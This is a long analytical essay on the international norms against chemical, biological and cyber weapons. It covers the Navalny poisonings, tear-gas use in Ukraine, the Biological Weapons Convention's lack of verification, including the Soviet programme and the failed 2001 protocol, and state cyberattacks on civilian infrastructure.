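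Alexei Navalny, the best-known opponent of President Putin, fell ill in August 2020 and went to Germany for treatment. European governments concluded that his attackers had used another Novichok agent. In both cases OPCW laboratories confirmed the type of poison, but the organisation did not say who had used it. Navalny returned to Russia five months later, was arrested immediately, and died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. The Russian authorities said he became ill after a walk and died of natural causes.

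Two years later Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that samples from Navalny's body contained epibatidine, a toxin from the skin of South American dart frogs. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia poisoned Alexei Navalny with lethal frog toxin, European nations say* (2026) quotes their statement that Russia had "the means, motive and opportunity" to administer it. The toxin does not occur naturally in Russia, but chemists can make it. The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, found that a state institute with links to the Novichok programme had published a method for making it in 2013.

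The laboratory result is more certain than the accusation. The five governments called the presence of epibatidine conclusively confirmed. The case against the Russian state is circumstantial, though strong, because Navalny was in its custody and few others could have reached him. In a November 2026 statement published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, Britain said without qualification that Russian operatives used Novichok in Salisbury, but called the 2024 poisoning "highly likely."

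Russia rejected the accusation. Its representative at the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, argued that toxins fall under the treaty on biological weapons and therefore outside the OPCW's remit. But the CWC covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin, and its Schedule 1 includes two natural toxins, saxitoxin and ricin. Tarabrin's argument would move the case from the CWC, which has laboratories and inspectors, to the biological weapons treaty, which has neither. France's foreign minister also blurred the classification by accusing Putin of using "biological weapons."

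Britain and the European Union responded with sanctions in July 2026. Britain sanctioned two researchers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*, and the EU sanctioned six Russians, according to Radio Svoboda. Such sanctions may inconvenience the people named, but they are unlikely to deter a government that is willing to kill its opponents.

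### Why police may use tear gas and soldiers may not

Most accusations of Russian chemical use on the battlefield in Ukraine concern tear gas, a riot control agent. The CWC defines such agents as chemicals that are on none of its schedules and quickly cause irritation or disabling effects that wear off soon after exposure. Police may use them and armies may own them, but Article I forbids every member to use them "as a method of warfare."

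A government may use tear gas on its own citizens but not on enemy soldiers. The main difference is what happens to people who run from the gas. A crowd on a street can usually disperse, and police can break it up without shooting. Soldiers who leave a trench are exposed to gunfire and drones. According to Western intelligence findings that Reuters reported in 2025, Russian troops use tear gas to force soldiers into the open, which makes the irritant part of an attack meant to kill.

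Using tear gas in combat could also lead to escalation. A soldier who sees a cloud drifting towards him can't tell whether it is tear gas or something lethal, and his commanders may respond as if it were lethal. Gas warfare in the First World War began with irritants. An army that regularly used tear-gas munitions would already have much of the equipment and training needed to switch to deadlier agents. A rule against all gas in combat avoids these problems because nobody has to judge how harmful a particular cloud is.

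Dropping a gas grenade into a defended trench is clearly a "method of warfare." The treaty does not define the term, so governments can still argue about marginal cases, such as using gas to control a riot in a prisoner-of-war camp.

### The evidence from Ukraine

In May 2024 the OPCW said that the accusations Russia and Ukraine had made against each other were "insufficiently substantiated." By November it had results from two laboratories that had separately tested a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Both found the tear gas CS, according to The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*. The OPCW issued two more reports at Ukraine's request. The second covered three incidents in October 2024 (OPCW, 2025), and the third, from June 2025, again confirmed CS. None of the three reports named the attacker.

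Ukraine tried to fill this gap with a national report, published on 17 November 2026, that concentrates on one attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Investigators concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a tear-gas grenade on Ukrainian troops, and they found a video of the attack on Telegram, according to stol.it's *Russland setzte Tränengas gegen ukrainische Truppen ein*. They also traced how the grenades reach the front. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* reports the Ukrainian foreign ministry's account that a Russian state defence company mass-produces the grenades, and a military arsenal stores them and supplies them to front-line units.

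The Kyiv Independent's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents* reports that the OPCW Secretariat confirmed that its designated laboratories had found CS in the samples and that the investigation's methods met its technical standards. The Secretariat did not say that Russia had carried out the attack. The finding of CS therefore has independent support, but the identification of the drone's operators depends on one side in the war, even if its procedures were sound.

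Ukraine's larger numbers are less certain. Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 cases since 2022, and that soldiers needed medical treatment in about 3,000 of them. But its army lacks detectors that can tell one chemical from another, because they cost between $100,000 and $600,000 each. In one month of autumn 2024, it recorded 323 cases and could identify the substance in only 15. The total is best read as a count of reported gas attacks, very few of which laboratories have confirmed.

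The FDD (2024), an American think tank, notes that some of the allegations concern chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. This would be a graver breach, because chloropicrin is on Schedule 3 and so does not count as a riot control agent, even for police use. The OPCW's confirmed findings concern CS.

#### Russia's denials

Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. At the OPCW conference in November 2026, Tarabrin called the charges a baseless "smear campaign" and said that Ukraine uses chloropicrin and tear gas, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. TASS's *Ukraine's chemical weapon provocations, terrorism* records his earlier claims that Russian troops had found abandoned laboratories where Ukrainians made toxic chemicals, and that Ukraine planned to stage attacks and blame Russia. Russia says it has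 given the OPCW supporting photographs and videos. No published OPCW finding supports these accusations.

Russia's procedural objection has more substance. Its mission argued in July 2025 that Ukraine had asked for technical assistance, which allows the OPCW to assess an incident but not to investigate it (TASS, *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances*). It also complained that the samples came only from the Ukrainian side. The Secretariat's powers are indeed limited, and its head acknowledged in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that it cannot begin an investigation on its own initiative. But three weeks after making this complaint, Russia announced it had requested a technical mission of its own.

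The 2018 decision that created the Syrian identification team could also be used in Ukraine. If a member is investigating a possible chemical attack on its territory and asks for help, the director-general may send experts to help identify the perpetrators. On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the EU called for that kind of identification, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

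Russia has already faced some consequences. The United States and Britain have imposed sanctions on the Russian troops responsible for chemical defence, their commander and several suppliers. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. It received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*.

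### Allegations against Sudan

The United States announced in 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the previous year in its civil war. It imposed sanctions but published little of its evidence, and Sudan denied the charge. By November 2026 Britain was citing reports that suggested "more systematic use," though it added "if substantiated" and asked Sudan to finish its own investigation.

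The evidence on Sudan is much weaker than the evidence on Syria or even on tear gas in Ukraine. One government has made a formal accusation, others are worried, and no international body has publicly confirmed an attack. An inquiry by Sudan into its own army is unlikely to settle the matter. Another member could demand a challenge inspection, but it would have to risk its reputation on a procedure nobody has ever used.

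### A surviving taboo or a fading one

All the accused governments deny the charges. By Price's argument, their denials show that the taboo is alive. Russia's counter-accusations fit this reading well, because accusing Ukraine of using chloropicrin makes sense only if using it is a disgrace. Governments' actions are also evidence of the taboo. Syria gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and its new leaders are looking for the rest. No state has used gas since 2013 on anything like the scale of Iraq's attacks on Iran. Syria relied mostly on chlorine. Russia is accused of using tear gas in battle and of secretly using lethal poisons, mainly against individuals.

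Yet violators could also wear the norm down this way. Chlorine is legal to own, police can legally use tear gas, and Russia claims that frog toxin falls under another treaty. In each case the accused government has been able to stay near a boundary of the ban, where the facts or the law are much easier to dispute than if it had openly fired nerve-gas shells at an army.

Ukraine had counted about 4,600 cases when the OPCW first confirmed CS in November 2024, and more than 14,000 two years later. That is an average of nearly 400 new cases a month, compared with monthly counts of between about 320 and 450 in the second half of 2024. If the Ukrainian figures are even roughly consistent over time, three OPCW reports, several rounds of sanctions and the lost elections have made no visible difference to how often Russian troops use gas. Russia still denies using it, so for tear gas, at least, the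 norm now affects Russia's statements more than its tactics.

Other members' support for the OPCW has limits too. Life, a Russian tabloid and not a strong source, reported that the OPCW planned to suspend some operations from December 2026 because members owed it 20 million euros, nearly a quarter of its annual budget.

Britain goes further and argues that Russia's example is spreading. The FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* links the erosion of the norm to the growing number of allegations around the world. That is possible, but allegations may also be growing because there are more wars, or more soldiers with cameras to record them. A confirmed case in Sudan would support the British argument better than more allegations would, because it would identify a new user of chemical weapons.

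Ukraine is the most interesting evidence on the other side. Its forces have plenty of drones, could easily obtain tear gas, and by their own count have faced thousands of gas attacks. Yet Ukraine told the OPCW that its forces do not use riot control agents against Russian troops. If that is true, Ukraine, unlike Iran for most of the 1980s, is giving up a weapon that is readily available to it and that its enemy evidently finds useful. It also has a practical reason not to use gas, because it depends on arms from governments that would find it hard to defend an ally that did.

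## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without verification

The ban on biological weapons is two decades older than the ban on chemical weapons but has no inspectors, so it gives some idea of what a possession ban can do without them. Biological weapons spread living agents, such as anthrax bacteria or the smallpox virus, or toxins, which are poisons that living things make. Unlike code, these are physical materials that somebody has to grow, store and release. But nearly everything needed to produce them also has a civilian use.

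### What the treaty forbids

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, also bans possessing them. Brown and Friedman, in *A Cyber Warfare Convention?*, call it the first treaty to outlaw the development, production and storage of a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

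Members of the convention may not develop, make, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for" protective or other peaceful purposes. This test of purpose is an early form of the general purpose criterion that the chemical treaty later adopted. Members also may not have equipment designed to deliver such agents in war. Defensive research is legal, and this exception is broad. A laboratory testing a vaccine against weapons-grade anthrax, for example, has a reason to make some.

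The Biological Weapons Convention had 189 members by May 2025 (CBW Events, 2025), but no international body checks whether they comply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the arrangement "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings." A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia made the first formal complaint in 2022, about American support for laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an inquiry. The treaty's support office in Geneva has three permanent posts and a fourth that lasts until 2027, while the OPCW employs several hundred people.

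Brown and Friedman attribute the lack of verification to Cold War mistrust. The United States also had little reason to insist on verification. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, so the United States was not giving up anything it still wanted by joining.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, started the largest biological weapons programme in history at about the time the treaty took effect.

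Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s and officially part of the civilian biotechnology industry. It made vaccines and antibiotics, but its institutes also worked on smallpox, Marburg virus and antibiotic-resistant plague. Each institute had a cover story for outsiders and for many of its own staff. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war came. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, estimated in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the whole programme employed some 60,000 people at its peak, about half of them in Biopreparat. Nobody has been able to check that number fully, but later historians have arrived at similar ones.

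#### Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The authorities blamed meat from infected animals, and KGB officers took the hospital records. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and said so publicly in 1980. The Soviet government maintained its explanation, and in 1988 it sent doctors to the United States to present it in detail. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and people can catch it from meat.

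Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB. In 1993 they and their colleagues published evidence that the victims had inhaled the bacteria rather than eaten them in bad meat. Meselson had led a team to the city to find out where the victims had been. In 1994 the team reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, and that animals had died in villages further along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April 1979. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

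#### Exposure

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a business trip to Paris. Western governments already suspected a Soviet weapons programme, and had satellite pictures and the dispute over Sverdlovsk to go on, but they had not had a witness of his rank. London and Washington confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied running a weapons programme, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work. Alibek, who had helped to organise the deception, left for the United States in 1992.

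That year President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it. He also acknowledged the weapons programme and ordered it to end. Britain, the United States and Russia agreed on reciprocal visits, but these stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Later Russian governments again denied that the programme had existed.

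The violation went on for about seventeen years before it came to light through two defectors, two persistent pathologists and a change of government. The treaty's own procedures contributed nothing to exposing it.

### Why a fermenter is hard to inspect

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same fermenter, a heated and stirred tank for growing microbes, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current talks on the treaty, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil (*Embaixador brasileiro diz que consenso global é crucial para salvar Convenção*, 2026) that a brewery or a cheese factory could make a biological weapon.

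He was right about growing the agent, which is the easier part. A weapon also needs particles small enough to lodge in the lungs and tough enough to survive being sprayed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, dropped its plans for biological agents because they were hard to develop and spread, according to Brown and Friedman. But a government with thousands of scientists can solve these problems, and the dryers and mills it needs are also sold to drug and food companies.

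Inspectors can learn much less from measuring quantities of a biological agent than from measuring quantities in a chemical plant. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours. A government therefore needs only a vial in a freezer and a factory that usually makes something else, rather than a stockpile that inspectors could count. Stepnogorsk was supposed to work roughly this way. Staff can also sterilise a tank with steam before inspectors arrive.

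Inspections could also expose trade secrets. A drug company's most valuable possession may be the strain of microbe that makes its product. A chemical sample shows what a factory makes, but a swab containing a few living cells could let a competitor grow the strain and start production.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1994 the members set up a group to negotiate an inspection protocol. By the spring of 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, members would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, a new organisation would have visited some of them at random, and any member could have requested an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak. In July the United States rejected the draft and said that rewriting could not fix it. In December, at the treaty's review conference, the United States proposed closing down the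 group.

American officials argued above all that the protocol would not catch cheats. They said that if inspectors announced a visit well in advance and went to a site the government had itself declared, they would see only legitimate work such as vaccine production, and their report would then help a violator appear compliant. Supporters conceded that no visit could prove innocence, but replied that a cheat would have to keep its declarations, purchases and staff consistent for years, and that inspectors are good at noticing when these do not match. UN inspectors had recently found such a mismatch in Iraq. The country had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need, and in 1995 it admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin. But those inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and the protocol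 offered nothing similar.

The United States also said that visits would endanger trade secrets and reveal weaknesses in its defences against germ attack. Supporters had a good answer on trade secrets, because the draft let the host decide how much visitors saw on routine visits, and chemical companies had operated under tougher inspections since 1997. But that control also made it easier for a host to hide things. On defence, critics replied that other countries had reason to worry about secret research. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial parts and copied a Soviet bomblet to study the threat. The government considered this work defensive and legal, though it would probably have judged the same work by Russia less favourably.

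Countries also disagreed about export controls. Iran and other developing countries wanted the protocol to curb the Australia Group's controls on dual-use goods. The United States feared that the text would weaken those controls, though the text did not require the group to disband.

The American objection about detection was strong against anyone who expected the protocol to verify compliance the way inspectors verify the destruction of a chemical stockpile. It was a weaker reason for having no verification measures at all, and Washington offered no inspection system of its own.

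### The talks in late 2026

In 2022 the members set up a new working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification on its agenda for the first time in 21 years. By the end of August 2026 they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. Meyer told delegates to go home and "think about if they want to be serious" after they refused, on the opening day of the August session, to confirm wording they had accepted in informal meetings.

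The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would not produce inspectors even if all states agreed to it. It proposed another working group, which would develop verification measures and report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The measures would have to yield credible evidence of violations without harming national security, intellectual property or economic development, a combination that negotiators failed to achieve in 2001. Meyer suggested in August that some of the report's decisions might have to take effect at the 2027 conference instead.

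Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions, while the United States has questioned the phrase "legally-binding." Export controls are again among the hardest subjects. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused licence, and exporters want to keep the final say, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also reports. On the last morning in August, about a dozen delegations argued over whether one sentence on trade rules should mention the treaty's article on peaceful cooperation, according to a United Nations transcript. They also agreed that morning on what future verification talks should cover, by borrowing the structure of the treaty's definition of what it bans.

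President Trump surprised the convention's members in September 2025 by promising the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged governments to use the political opening and worry less about the details. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*. Software could help analysts compare declarations with trade data or scientific papers. But it can't create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to (Georgetown Security Studies Review, *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*).

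The working group's final session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding." A few delegates privately wonder whether a different forum would work better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol. The Protocol bans only the use of such weapons, so governments could concentrate on investigating suspected attacks without arguing about who may buy fermenters.

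### Cheating on possession, restraint in use

Biological weapons have seen little use, which is odd given how easy it is to cheat on the ban. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. Since 1945, no investigation has confirmed that an army used germs in battle, and all five cases that Brown and Friedman list of states using unconventional weapons in this period involved chemical weapons.

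Secrecy might explain part of this. A government that denies having a weapon can't easily train its army to use it, and would expose the violation by doing so. Secrecy may also hide attacks. An attack can pass for a natural outbreak, and it took more than a decade to settle the cause of 66 deaths in a city with a military germ laboratory. In Rhodesia, an anthrax epidemic infected some 10,000 people in the last years of the civil war, and researchers still disagree about whether government forces started it. The record is therefore good evidence that no large attacks took place, but rather poor evidence that there were no small, deniable ones.

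The case for the norm is stronger on possession than on use. Brown and Friedman find that the number of states with chemical or biological weapons fell most steeply just after the treaties opened for signature. They add that nobody has reliably estimated how many states would have given up the weapons anyway, and that some gave them up before they had to. CBW Events credits the BWC with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That seems fair for undecided governments.

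The stigma against biological weapons led the Soviet Union to lie about its programme but not to end it. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues in the programme had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the former American weapons sites and found no programme. Without inspections, Soviet officials had no reason to believe that other countries were complying, which made their own violation easier to justify.

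Iraq is a useful test because it plainly did not respect the ban on gas. By the time of the 1991 Gulf War, it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, but it did not fire them, nor did it use gas against the American-led coalition. Fear of retaliation, rather than respect for a special rule against biological weapons, explains both decisions.

Biological weapons also have military drawbacks. Sunlight, wind and weather can ruin an attack, and casualties appear only after a day or more, too late for a commander who needs to take a trench that day. Some agents can spread back to the attacker's own side. Biological weapons offered no good equivalent to the mustard gas that Iraq used against massed infantry. They still had some military value, or the Soviet Union would probably not have spent so much on them. Soviet planners intended many of them for use against cities and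 rear areas in a war with the United States, and nuclear weapons helped prevent that war.

Governments have thus refrained from using biological weapons mostly because the weapons are hard to control and because they fear retaliation. The norm has seldom had to restrain a government that had a convenient biological weapon and a good occasion to use it. That could change if biologists ever learn to make an agent that acts quickly and stops where the attacker wants it to, because governments would then lose their best practical reason not to use one. Meyer told delegates in August 2026 about recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, though designing a virus is still a long way from making a controllable weapon.

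## Cyber operations against civilian infrastructure

Biological weapons are hard to control, so governments have rarely had good reason to break the ban on them. Cyber operations are much more convenient. A government can use code or stolen passwords to spy on a network, disrupt it or damage the machines it runs. It can do this cheaply from its own territory, usually without killing anyone and with a fair chance of denying it credibly. Governments therefore have much more reason to break a norm against such operations, and no treaty backs that norm.

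### The 2015 norms

In July 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the UN on eleven norms for cyberspace. Under the most important, Norm F, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or stops it from serving the public. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals, though each government draws up its own list. The wording is close to a White House proposal of October 2014, which The Cipher Brief quotes in an article that calls cyber norms "especially naïve." But the UN version covers only activity that violates a state's obligations under international law, so a government can claim that its attack was lawful and did not break the norm.

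Under other norms, states should not let attackers operate from their territory and should help when another country's infrastructure is attacked. Tonga's delegate said that foreign partners helped the country in 2025 after ransomware locked its national health information system (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026, automatic transcript).

The norms are voluntary because of a disagreement that *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* (Nye, 2017) traces to 1999, when Russia proposed a UN treaty to ban electronic and information weapons, including propaganda. The United States saw the proposal as an attempt to limit American capabilities, and it still considered a broad treaty unverifiable and deceptive when Nye wrote. The experts who drafted the norms were also only advisers to the UN Secretary-General and could not commit their governments. Because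 the text was voluntary, they did not have to define a cyber weapon or find a way to check that a state had none. G20 leaders endorsed the norms.

### A taboo on targets

Nye thought a taboo on possessing cyber weapons was impossible, because whether a program is a weapon depends on its user's intent. A program that searches a network for weak points, for example, is as useful to an engineer repairing them as to an intruder exploiting them. He proposed a taboo on attacking certain targets instead. The United States had already proposed that states not use cyber tools against civilian facilities in peacetime, rather than offering a pledge of "no first use" of cyber weapons.

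A rule against an action does not need rewriting whenever the technology changes. At the UN in July 2026, Brazil's delegate said the norms remained relevant because they focus on actions rather than specific technologies.

The Second World War suggests that rules about targets are weaker than bans on weapons, since in Europe the ban on gas held better than the restraint on attacking cities. Rules about targets leave the weapon itself acceptable, so armed forces can train with it and include it in their plans. They can also dispute what counts as a protected target, because a power grid supplies barracks as well as hospitals. The United States put its election systems on its list of critical infrastructure, but Nye noted that Russia clearly did not accept that the norm protected them.

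Responsible behaviour in this sense also applies largely to peacetime, as Lawfare points out. In war, the law of armed conflict takes over and forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. But governments remain reluctant to say how its rules apply to cyber operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026).

### Attacks since Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in June 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably destroyed about a thousand of them. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

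Stuxnet predates the norms and might not have broken them. In *Why International Order in Cyberspace Is Not Inevitable*, the American defence analyst Brian Mazanec (2015) counts the Iranian centrifuges it attacked as a military target. Iran apparently replied with less discriminating attacks. In 2012 one attack wiped data from some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and another campaign blocked the websites of American banks for months. Four of the six major attacks Mazanec examined had civilian targets.

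The first clear test of the UN norm came five months after the experts agreed on it. On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and remotely opened circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost electricity for up to six hours, until engineers restored it by manually switching equipment. A second attack a year later cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour. Ukraine blamed Russia. Nye noted that nobody raised the first blackout as a possible breach of the new norm, and added that Russia could argue that a peacetime norm did not apply to its conflict with Ukraine.

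NotPetya was far more destructive. In June 2017 attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It spread abroad from companies' Ukrainian offices through their internal networks, stopping container terminals run by the shipping firm Maersk and production at the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, yet the program also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, much as British gas at Loos drifted back onto British troops.

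More recent attacks have done less damage but reached more countries. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a small Norwegian dam, releasing water for about four hours. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers that August. On 29 December 2025 attackers struck Poland, a NATO member, hitting about 30 wind and solar sites and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. They damaged control equipment but failed to cut off power or heat.

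The United States may have broken the norm too. After American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, President Trump said that the lights in Caracas had gone out largely because of "a certain expertise" that the United States had. He did not elaborate, but many people took him to mean a cyberattack. If they were right, he came close to boasting about a kind of attack that the United States had asked other countries to renounce.

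The evidence from the 2026 war with Iran is harder to assess. SC Media's *What the Iran cyberattacks can teach boards about cyber warfare*, an opinion column, reports that 96 per cent of Iran's internet went down in February and calls this a record cyberattack. But Iran's government has shut down the internet itself in earlier crises. The column also describes an attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company, in which intruders sent a command that wiped more than 200,000 devices. Ambulance crews could no longer transmit heart readings to hospitals and had to use radios and handwritten notes. Iran told the UN in July that the United States and Israel had combined cyberattacks on its essential civilian services with their military strikes.

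### Spying, preparing and attacking

A cyber operation can spy by copying information, prepare for later by keeping a way into a network open, or attack by changing or stopping something. All three begin with the same kind of break-in, but very different norms apply to them. International law does not generally prohibit espionage, and most capable states practise it. In 2024 it became public that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had entered American telephone companies and collected call records. The United States regarded this as a grave breach of security, but it was recognisably spying.

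Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, seems to have been preparing an attack. The United States and four allies exposed it in May 2023. American agencies later said that it had entered communications, energy, transport and water systems and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. Such systems contain little worth stealing, which is partly why the agencies concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis. One victim was the public utility that supplies electricity and water to the small town of Littleton, Massachusetts. China denies any involvement, but according to press reports in 2025, Chinese officials hinted in a private meeting that the intrusions were linked to American support for Taiwan.

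Volt Typhoon has not cut off anyone's power, so it is unclear whether it has broken Norm F. The norm resembles the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas but allowed stockpiles. Unlike gas stored in a government's own depots, however, Volt Typhoon's access is already inside American utilities. An American official who finds the intruders during a crisis over Taiwan can't easily tell whether they are about to act, and might recommend striking first.

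A ban on preparing attacks would require a way to distinguish preparation from spying, and Nye doubted that states could forbid even the planting of programs for espionage. The problem has since become more urgent. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* lists long-term "pre-positioning" among the reasons cyber threats are at the top of Western governments' security agendas.

### Why inspectors cannot check

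A government that showed its cyber weapons to a rival's inspectors would risk making the weapons useless, because the rival could get the flaws they exploit fixed. Managed access, which protects trade secrets during inspections of chemical plants, would not help, because concealing the flaws would keep the inspectors from seeing what they had come to inspect.

Counting cyber weapons would not show whether they had spread. The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. An unknown group obtained it and published it in April 2017, and two months later attackers used it to spread the NotPetya malware. The agency still had its own copy, so a check of its stocks would have found nothing missing.

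Some attackers need no special tool. Volt Typhoon relied heavily on stolen passwords and administration programs that were already on its victims' computers. The attackers who hit Stryker sent their command through the kind of system companies use to manage their own devices. Inspectors at the attackers' offices might have found only ordinary computers and a list of passwords.

Defenders can do some of the checking for a norm about targets, because they can search their own networks without a treaty. But they are often slow to find intruders, and some American companies failed to notice Volt Typhoon for five years. Even after finding an intruder, a defender still has to work out who sent it.

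### Attribution and punishment

To identify an attacker, investigators compare its code, servers and working habits with those from earlier cases. Governments also draw on their own intelligence, but often withhold some of it to protect their sources. No international body does for cyberattacks what the OPCW's laboratories do for chemical attacks, so the public usually has to trust the accuser.

| Operation | First public accusations by governments | Delay | Main consequences |
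|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered June 2010 | Iran, against the United States and Israel | About ten months after discovery | No penalties; apparent Iranian retaliation in 2012 |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Ukraine, against Russia | Days | American indictments in October 2020 |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Ukraine, then Britain and the United States, against Russia | Days for Ukraine, nearly eight months for the others | American sanctions in 2018, EU sanctions and American indictments in 2020 |
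| Volt Typhoon, from 2019 or earlier | The United States and four allies, against China | About four years in the longest cases | Public warnings; removal of malicious code from hijacked routers |
| Albanian government services, July 2022 | Albania and the United States, against Iran | Less than two months | Albania broke off relations; American sanctions |

Victims tend to accuse attackers quickly, but penalties can take years. In October 2020, nearly five years after the first Ukrainian blackout, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the two blackouts and NotPetya. The officers are unlikely to stand trial while they stay in Russia.

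Attribution has become faster, though not always clearer. Poland's prime minister blamed groups linked to the Russian intelligence services about two weeks after the attack on the country's energy sites. A security company suspected hackers from Russian military intelligence, while Poland's response team pointed to a group associated with Russia's domestic security service. Russia can exploit such disagreement, even though it doesn't clear Russia of responsibility. Cuba told the UN in July 2026 that many attributions are false and politically motivated.

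That month the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations from Russia over attacks on EU members and Ukraine, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Russia's delegate called the accusations "fabricated." The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues that defence alone is inadequate and that attackers should face consequences through courts and sanctions. Governments have used both against Russian hackers for years without stopping them. Stronger measures are harder to justify legally. *The Illusion of Sovereignty* (Andreichyn and Demediuk, 2026) argues that current doctrine recognises a cyberattack only if its effects resemble those of a physical strike. An attacker can therefore do considerable harm without giving the victim legal grounds for a military reply.

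Since 2018 the United States has also tried to stop attacks at their source. Under a doctrine called persistent engagement, its Cyber Command continually looks for opponents in foreign networks and disrupts their operations. During the 2018 American elections, for example, it reportedly cut off the internet access of a Russian organisation that spread political messages under false names. Supporters expect both sides to learn from these encounters what the other will tolerate, and limits to emerge over time without a treaty.

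Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, accept that this strategy may burden America's opponents but think it unlikely to bring long-term stability. Richard Harknett, who helped develop the theory behind the doctrine, replied in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (2026). The record does not settle the dispute, because nobody outside government can count the attacks that Cyber Command prevented. Volt Typhoon and the attack in Poland give little reason to think that America's opponents have learned restraint. The owner of a foreign network may also see American operators inside it much as Americans see Volt Typhoon.

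### Why the worst attacks have not happened

No state is known to have used a cyberattack to black out a rival's cities for weeks or poison their water. As of 2015, Mazanec knew of no deaths from cyberattacks, and the confirmed number is still very small. In one well-documented case, a hospital patient in London died in 2024 after ransomware delayed blood tests, but the attackers were criminals. Optimists see this record as evidence that states are holding back.

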